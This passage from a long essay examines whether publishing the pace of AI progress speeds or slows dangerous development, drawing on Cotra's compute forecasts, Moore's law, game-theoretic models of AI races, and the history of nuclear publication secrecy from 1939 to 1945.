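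Cotra's 2020 draft report addressed a better question: how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She considered several biological reference points, including the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation evolution performed as a whole. She spread her confidence across these hypotheses and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to Epoch AI's summary of the method. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would become more efficient and developers would increase their spending.

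Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Estimating how much computation was necessary was always a bigger problem than estimating the rate of progress. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the model's estimates of the necessary computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, which is 73 doublings. A dath ilani who recovered a perfect record of computing history would face the same difficulty, because the record wouldn't show how much computing power a mind needs.

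When Cotra announced the draft, she said she would prefer that people not spread it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting just the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She gave two reasons, neither of them about information hazards: the conclusions did not yet represent the institutional view of her employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the report might contain errors. She had put the whole draft in a folder that readers could open, and wanted their comments.

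### What a date makes people do

A near date need not make anyone hurry. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Chris Gottbrath and colleagues, a group of astronomers, pointed out that someone with a long calculation may finish sooner by doing nothing for a while and then buying a faster computer. Suppose the calculation would take time *T* on today's machine and speed doubles every *d* months. After a wait of *s* months, the total time is

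$$s + T \cdot 2^{-s/d}$$

If *T* is longer than *d*/ln 2, this total falls at first as *s* increases, so waiting gets the calculation finished sooner. With a doubling time of 18 months, the threshold is 26 months. A five-year calculation would finish about a year early if the researchers waited 22 months before starting it. Someone who wrongly believed that computers had stopped improving would start at once and finish later.

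This is partly a joke, but the same reasoning applies to an AI project that is too expensive today. A patient funder who knows the trend may wait until computing gets cheaper, but may not if they expect competitors to start now, so the decision depends on what funders know about one another. Information about pace can therefore delay a project or bring it forward, though people who propose hiding it always fear that it will bring projects forward.

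Some people have acted quickly on such trends. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He predicted that the United States government would have to take charge of AGI development, and urged AI companies to guard their secrets much better. He also started an investment fund to bet on the forecast, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. This is an unusually clear example of someone inferring a date from a rate of progress and raising a large sum to invest on that basis, but it is only one example, and the investors might have bought AI shares anyway.

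Cotra's report could affect funding more directly. Astral Codex Ten predicted that it would influence millions of dollars in grants, since Open Philanthropy had commissioned it and probably controlled most AI safety funding. In this case, an early date would have meant more money for reducing the danger.

### Moore's law as a shared expectation

Computer chips are the best-documented case of a published trend changing behaviour. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in a trade magazine. He observed that the most economical number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and saw no reason for this to stop for at least a decade. At that rate, a chip would have 65,000 components by 1975. That year he revised the doubling time to two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for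 decades.

Chip makers came to treat the trend Moore had described as a timetable. A new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, materials and design software, which different companies must start developing years in advance. Timing matters because a supplier that finishes early has nobody to sell to, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. If they all expect the same pace, they can finish together without anyone directing them. From the early 1990s, American companies wrote the schedule down in a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and continued until 2016. It listed what each future generation would require and which problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

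The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), described such trends as self-fulfilling prophecies, which persist partly because technologists believe they will. His example was supercomputer designers, who used the expected rate of improvement to judge how fast their next machine had to be. If everyone expects a tenfold gain in five years, a company that plans for a fivefold gain can expect to fall behind. The economist Kenneth Flamm has linked the roadmaps to a speed-up during the 1990s, when the semiconductor industry went from a new manufacturing generation every three years to one every two. But competition was also fierce in those years, and it is hard to separate the two effects without a similar industry that had no roadmap.

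Belief in Moore's law was not enough to sustain it, however. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) calculated that keeping up Moore's doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry also expected processor clock speeds to keep rising, but they levelled off in the mid-2000s because the chips got too hot. And many technologies improve exponentially without a famous prediction. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy and colleagues, 2013) studied 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy technologies, and found that their costs could be forecast fairly well by assuming a steady exponential fall. Moore's article probably helped companies coordinate and may have made progress somewhat faster, but chips would have improved without it, quite possibly along another exponential curve.

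METR's chart could also become self-fulfilling, but not in the same way as a chip roadmap. A roadmap listed the parts that suppliers had to deliver and when, whereas METR's chart shows only the outcome, so suppliers can't use it to decide what to build. A lagging company could still use it to see how far behind it was, and an investor could take it as evidence that the next model would be worth paying for. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the chart measures skills AI companies already train for, but does not claim that the companies are aiming at the chart.

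### The dispute over publishing AI trends

Critics have worried about scenarios at least as much as charts. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and the United States and China race for the lead. It had one ending in which humanity dies and one in which developers slow down in time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues hoped that a concrete story would help people avoid the bad ending. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that they had made frightening outcomes more likely by making them look unavoidable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, complained that such material was practically marketing for those companies, since it supported their claim that AGI was imminent. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read *AI 2027*, but this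 does not show what he did as a result.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended publishing accurate reports of what AI systems can do in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He accepted that such reports might attract investment, but thought they reduced the risk significantly because people who understood the systems would prepare for them better. He thought this benefit outweighed any harm from faster progress. OpenAI now argues that AI companies should have to report publicly on how far AI is speeding up their research. Naam wants the same, although he thinks the published charts have exaggerated the danger.

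The events of November 2026 provide some evidence of what people infer from such knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared early that month, with much of the underlying evidence removed because Anthropic thought that evidence could speed up other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI models. Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months.

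At least some of these changes in expected dates led to calls for caution. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expected AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but he became only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still prevent it. Zvi thought some people were overreacting, and asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, the report worked much like an attention hazard, by getting people to act on information they already had, though the result was alarm rather than a rush to build.

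But most of the people in these accounts were already worried about AI. Public reactions are a biased sample, because an investor who read the same report and bought shares would have had no reason to announce it on a forum. Nobody has shown whether METR's charts have done more to attract money for AI development or to build support for restraint. Christiano's claim that publication helps on balance and Huang's claim that a frightening scenario does harm are both judgments.

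Developers may learn less from the charts than everyone else does. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. By then the developer has been testing the model for months, and competitors can buy access and run their own tests. If the charts were taken down, developers would still know most of what they know now about the pace of AI, but legislators and journalists would have to rely on what the companies chose to say.

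## How information about rivals changes a race

An AI company can test its own models before it releases them, but it has to guess what its competitors have built since their last release. It might spend more time on safety if it learned that they were far behind, or rush if it learned that they were close. Economists and other researchers have modelled this choice as a game, and in the best-known model the world is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

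### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

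A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader would like to take every precaution and still win, but if it is too careful, the follower can overtake it by being less careful. To beat a leader with safety level *s*, the follower must drop its own safety level to just under *s* − *D*, so its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It has nothing to gain from overtaking as long as

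$$s - D \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D* is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Raising enmity to 1 increases the chance of disaster to 80%. The follower loses in both cases, but the race is dangerous because the follower is close enough that the leader cuts safety to stay ahead.

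### What teams know about themselves and each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that don't know even their own capability. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

Suppose *n* such teams have capabilities spread evenly from 0 to *µ* and all choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

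If each team knows only its own capability *x*, its safety level is *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they will probably lose anyway, so they give up little by making their own AI less safe.

The results depend on *µ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so if *µ* is 10, skill can give a team a lead up to ten times that large. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

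| Enmity | *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues oversimplified their result when they summed it up as more information meaning more danger. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing more, but when enmity and *µ* are both fairly low, two teams that know both capabilities are safer than two that know only their own. When *µ* is high, the order reverses. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is possible only when *every* team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. If they know every team's capability, a reckless winner is possible whenever the top two are close.

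More teams usually raise the chance of disaster. With enmity of 1 and *µ* of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% if teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and from 42% to 67% if they know everyone's. But when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, more teams can lower the risk, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In a newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026), splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which is consistent with the general rule.

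The result for complete ignorance gives the strongest support for hiding the pace of progress. Researchers who have no idea how fast their field is moving are roughly in that position, and a published growth curve would end their ignorance. But secrecy between companies would not restore it. Even if every company hid its results from the others, each would still learn its own capability from its own experiments. In this model, having that knowledge alone is always at least as dangerous as complete ignorance.

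### When luck also matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the chance that state 1 wins is

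$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(k_1 - k_2)}}$$

Here *k* is a state's score (its capability minus its safety level), and *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If state 1's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, state 1 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the model approaches the earlier one.

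Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities increases risk overall when decisiveness and enmity are high, and reduces it when decisiveness is lower. Luck plays a larger part when decisiveness is lower, so two states with equal scores gain less from recklessness. A small cut *ε* in safety raises a state's chance of winning by about *mε*/4, where *m* is decisiveness, so halving *m* halves that gain. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to the same change in decisiveness, because much of the danger in their case comes from weak states gambling.

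For the values they plotted (*µ* of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* exceeds about 6. But the difference may be small, because at those values the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, which apply when luck plays no part, give a chance of disaster just under 50% in both conditions. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only your own capability, as in the earlier result.

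Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high near the end. That would favour openness at first and secrecy later. They also suggest that states will *believe* a race is decisive when they expect rapid and predictable progress. Knowing the pace of progress could therefore do harm even if it reveals nothing about rivals, because each state that sees a smooth growth curve may conclude that a little more effort will reliably put it ahead. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk unnecessarily. By the same reasoning, an accurate curve is more dangerous, because the racers would be right to believe it.

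In the basic version of the model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a reckless loser does no harm. In a version where the loser also tests its technology, the risk rises in all three conditions, partly because each state gets less of the benefit from its own precautions.

### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" is a famous example of a country misjudging its rival. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think it was far behind, stay out of an arms race and give way to their demands. But the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and concluded that America had to catch up. The United States tested its first such missile in 1958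 and built more quickly. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims or credibly shared its true capabilities. This fits both models. A state that knows only its own position, and thinks it is weak, takes risks it would not take if it knew how far ahead it was. A similar overestimate, of Germany's progress, had helped drive the American atomic bomb project. People also seem to behave this way in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead, though this finding came from exploratory analysis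 and the race was imaginary.

The missile gap is weaker evidence than it first appears, however. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after discovering that it was ahead. Some were presumably planned or ordered earlier, but ignorance of the Soviet position can't easily explain a 25-fold increase in the four years after that ignorance ended. Khrushchev also lied about Soviet capability as well as hiding it, and neither model includes lying. And the two countries were competing over numbers of missiles, whereas the models describe a race to be first with a technology that might go wrong if rushed.

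Emery-Xu and colleagues' other cases have a similar problem. They treat the space race as an example of *public* information making close rivals rush. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months. But Khrushchev made his boast in the same month as the Sputnik launch, so Americans learned almost together that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite and that it claimed to be mass-producing missiles. It is hard to say how much of the missile build-up was due to the true information and how much to the false.

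### A leader that can afford to slow down

Bostrom argued in his 2011 paper that a country that knows it is far ahead may do best to advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead. Suppose that, because of leaks, it can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond what its enemy has. If it introduces new generations faster, the enemy will copy them faster, so the lead stays the same while both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. A country that is already superior in conventional weapons could therefore end up worse off by rushing to invent the fission bomb, as could one that is sure of staying ahead in fission bombs by rushing to the hydrogen bomb.

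A lead may also be temporary, because some weapons eventually become so good that they are hard to improve, and rivals then catch up. A leader that hurries towards that point shortens its time ahead.

Bostrom did not say how large an acceptable lead is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, it would equal the enmity, since the leader can then take every precaution and a larger lead adds no safety. But a leader can follow this strategy only with a good estimate of its rival's position. The Americans of the late 1950s did not know they were ahead, so they could not have chosen to coast.

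Leaders can also lose their lead by sharing their work. Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper on openness that publishing algorithms and source code would leave AI developers more closely matched, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. A close race makes it harder to pause or to accept a safety measure that slows the AI down. If an otherwise finished AI needs six more months of work to make it safe, a leader with a three-month lead would have to let somebody else go first in order to do that work. And if many developers are near the frontier, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

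Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows why different kinds of openness can have different effects. Sharing source code reduces the lead, *D*. With enmity of 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Sharing information about capabilities doesn't change the lead but lets everyone know its size, and Bostrom thought the results would be mixed. He was much more favourable to openness about a project's goals, partly because rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to race it. This amounts to lowering enmity, *e*, and if it fell from 0.5 to 0.2, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could take every precaution. Bostrom also thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else.

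Bostrom considered being open early and secretive later, which resembles the policy Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests. But openness is attractive partly because it lets a developer promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and rivals have little reason to trust that promise if the developer can drop it when it matters most.

### Agreeing to slow down

In both race models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the other does. The leaders of several AI companies said in 2026 that they would like to slow down together, which would require each to respond to the others over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The model includes a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. The threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*,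 which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Firms can avoid this risk by *pacing*, or advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number measuring how dangerous it is to race from the threshold.

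- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two firms that start level at the threshold will not pace permanently, because either could profit by racing.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing and racing are both self-enforcing: each firm does best to do what the other does.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is self-enforcing and constant racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. So more danger makes restraint easier, because purely selfish firms have more to lose.

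Secrecy matters most in the middle range. Suppose a firm's new models stay hidden for a time *L* before it deploys them. A firm that secretly races can gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. If *L* is too long, cheating becomes worthwhile and the firms stop pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies, so that rivals learn about progress before deployment.

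This result points in the opposite direction from Armstrong and colleagues', in which rivals choose only once and knowing that another team is close can make them reckless. If rivals can respond to each other, knowing what the others are doing can make restraint possible. A government that hid the pace of AI from the companies themselves, if it could, might therefore make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain.

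More transparency does not always help, though. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that stop permanently instead of changing speed, and each learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. With long delays, both firms may race until disaster occurs. Shorter delays make it easier for each firm to respond, but they also reduce what it loses by waiting for the other to stop first. If a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, shortening the delay can at first eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, and only very short delays restore it.

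Other agreements would depend on trading knowledge. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries that can each choose a complete moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to do so.

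### Beyond two honest players

These results don't show how well a government could verify a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm eventually sees its rival's true capability, but a real inspector might miss a hidden project or misread a test, and a firm might release a weak model while withholding a strong one. The models also simplify who is racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh each model two players, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which concedes that companies and smaller states may also be in the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. It also argues that racing encourages secrecy, whereas the models treat what rivals know as fixed in advance.

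Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out the decision to enter the race, which is the most important omission for a policy of hiding the pace of progress. They assume that both states are already racing with fixed budgets, and they point out that most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. In dath ilan, the purpose of hiding the pace of computing is to keep anyone from entering. Such a policy could keep most potential competitors out and still make matters worse among the few who enter, if each knew its own strength but had to guess at the others'.

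## Nuclear secrecy from 1939 to 1979: what withholding achieved

In 1939 a small group of physicists tried to prevent a race with Germany for the atomic bomb by persuading their colleagues in other countries to stop publishing. Their leader was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis to England and then moved to New York. The campaign failed, but American physicists adopted much of his plan a year later, and the American government restricted publications about nuclear weapons for decades afterward. Historians have since read many of the letters, cables and secret reports, so they can often tell who learned what, when, and from whom.

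### Szilard and the French

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, only one other person had the idea in the six years before 1939, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who did not publish it. Szilard patented his version and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he also suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that the response was cool. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard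 then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons, and quickly published it. Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. The idea, which Szilard had kept quiet for five years, was now obvious to experts. They still didn't know how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction would work only if the number was comfortably above one.

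When Szilard raised secrecy with Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if they agreed to. Fermi also wrote to Paris two days later, but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

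Fermi and Szilard had reached the same result at Columbia University. Fermi disliked withholding it but went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, but the editors would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, the most respected nuclear theorist of the time, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to try. By early April the French were the main group that had not agreed.

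Joliot-Curie cabled back that he had studied the question and favoured publishing. Weart found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His team feared that rivals would publish first and that the team would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan for secrecy, and a mistaken news report had convinced them that Americans had already made the main result public. They doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of German hands. They also thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all, which was true of the only kind of bomb anyone had then considered.

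On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look more promising than it should have. The Columbia group's estimate of about two had made one look barely possible. The French estimate convinced many physicists. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and in Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, and that Szilard had come "within an inch of success."

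That seems generous. The French paper clearly prompted those letters, but Germans had discovered fission themselves, and newspapers were already speculating about explosive chain reactions. Few laboratories could make the measurement, so an agreement might have delayed German interest by some months. A delay of years seems unlikely, because the experts needed only a week to come up with the basic idea.

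### The American journals fall silent

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy, and suggested compensating young physicists whose careers would suffer if they didn't publish. In April 1940, at one of the committee's rare meetings, an admiral told the scientists that they were welcome to censor themselves.

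Szilard had already asked *Physical Review* to hold his own long paper on nuclear reactors. He then persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would create a new element that could undergo fission. That element, later named plutonium, was the fissile material in the Nagasaki bomb.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, without having seen the connection with weapons. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun writing to journal editors, proposing that they send every paper on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee would pass harmless papers, circulate the rest privately, and eventually publish them with their original dates. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory,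 replied that he would have opposed this six months earlier. But the German army was now defeating France, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

Breit's scheme answered most of the French team's objections. It protected authors' claims to be first, it had the backing of leading American scientists, and it covered only one country. It also came nine months into the war, when far fewer physicists needed persuading.

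Withholding research was harder to end than to begin. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the Berkeley team that discovered plutonium sent two letters to *Physical Review*, which did not print them until after the war. According to APS News (2024), the journal's editor was still asking officials for approval in March 1946. The physicist Edward Condon told him that more delay would only hamper research, but still wanted to check every possible way because of the "spy scare hysteria" of the time.

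Hiding the idea of plutonium probably gained little against Germany. Ord reports that German physicists worked it out independently in July 1940, two months after Turner, and that British physicists did so early in 1941. Soviet physicists missed the idea, but they also missed the neptunium paper, which was published in a journal they could read. That paper did little for them until 1943, when they went back to it after spies had told them why plutonium mattered.

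### The graphite measurement

The best candidate for a secret that changed the war is a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The two main options were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a common form of carbon. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson made the measurement and found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

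In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and got a much higher figure. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water from Norway, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the supply. The programme never built a working reactor. Weart thinks that if Fermi had published, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed." Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, blamed Bothe's error after the war. Ord treats the misjudgement of graphite as a surprisingly important obstacle for the programme.

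In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject most of this story. They translated the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment. His measurement of the graphite's neutron absorption was about 20% too high, mostly because he used the same wrong value as Fermi for how carbon scatters neutrons. The bigger problem was that the graphite really did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite that Fermi's group considered. Bothe dismissed boron as a cause, partly because a colleague had looked for it in electrical-grade graphite and found none.

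Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months later. The German army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but it still rejected graphite because it thought nobody could make a purer kind in practice. Germany was also very short of coke, which it needed to make both graphite and steel. The Americans had struggled to get enough pure graphite too, and succeeded only after finding an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and taking over a large manufacturer's production under the highest wartime priority. In 1980 a former student of Bothe's calculated that a reactor could have worked with the German graphite, but Park and colleagues think it would have been impractically large.

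Fermi's number would have shown Bothe that something was wrong with his own figure and might have led him to look for boron sooner. But Heisenberg had already predicted almost exactly the value that Fermi found, and Hanle had found the boron by April 1941. Soviet physicists had even published a correct assessment of graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, according to Ord, and the Germans apparently didn't notice it. Withholding the number may have left the Germans confused for some months. It can't explain why Germany had no suitable graphite in 1942, or why its army had lost interest in a project that would not help to win the war soon.

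German secrecy may have damaged the German programme as much as American secrecy did. The army passed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with those results and a better scattering value, he would have arrived at nearly the same figure for pure carbon as the Americans were using. American secrecy also kept information from future allies. The French team preferred heavy water when it escaped to Britain, and British physicists regarded graphite as unpromising until the Americans corrected them.

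### The missing papers

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium occasionally undergoes fission without outside neutrons. Two years later, as an air force lieutenant, he looked through recent American, British and German physics journals and found no mention of fission, although physicists had published almost a hundred papers on it in 1939 alone. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant secret work on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet project.

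He was right, and he worked it out without a spy. A gap in the literature is informative to a reader who knows what used to fill it. A move to radar or other war work would not explain why every paper on one promising subject had stopped at once in several countries. Breit's committee did allow some harmless papers through. Publishing a steady supply of dull ones might have hidden the gap, but that would have gone beyond withholding to something closer to deception. Ord sees no obvious way for the Americans to have avoided giving this clue. He dates the Soviet inference to 1940, two years before the letter to Stalin.

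It is uncertain whether the letter had much effect. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) summarises an interview with Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, who said it was unclear why the government reconsidered the bomb and that the letter may have played some role. The official in charge of science had not answered Flyorov's earlier letters. Stalin also had better sources by then. John Cairncross, a British official and Soviet spy, had passed on a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb in September 1941, seven months before Flyorov wrote. In November 1942 Stalin called in four senior scientists and asked how seriously he should take the information he had. They told him the work was important, and he ordered a project.

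The story is good evidence that outsiders can detect secrecy from its traces, but much weaker evidence that those traces gave the Soviet Union the bomb any sooner. Without spies, Stalin would have had to decide based on a lieutenant's inference from journals, and he might well have ignored it.

### Spies, Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Ord estimates that the American project had a peak workforce of about 125,000, almost one in every thousand people in the country, and that some 500,000 people worked on it in total. Most of them did not know what they were making. The American public learned of the project only when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. This is the closest any real society has come to dath ilan's secret project, though dath ilan's involves a fifth of the world's smart people and lasts for generations, while full-scale work on the American project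 lasted three years.

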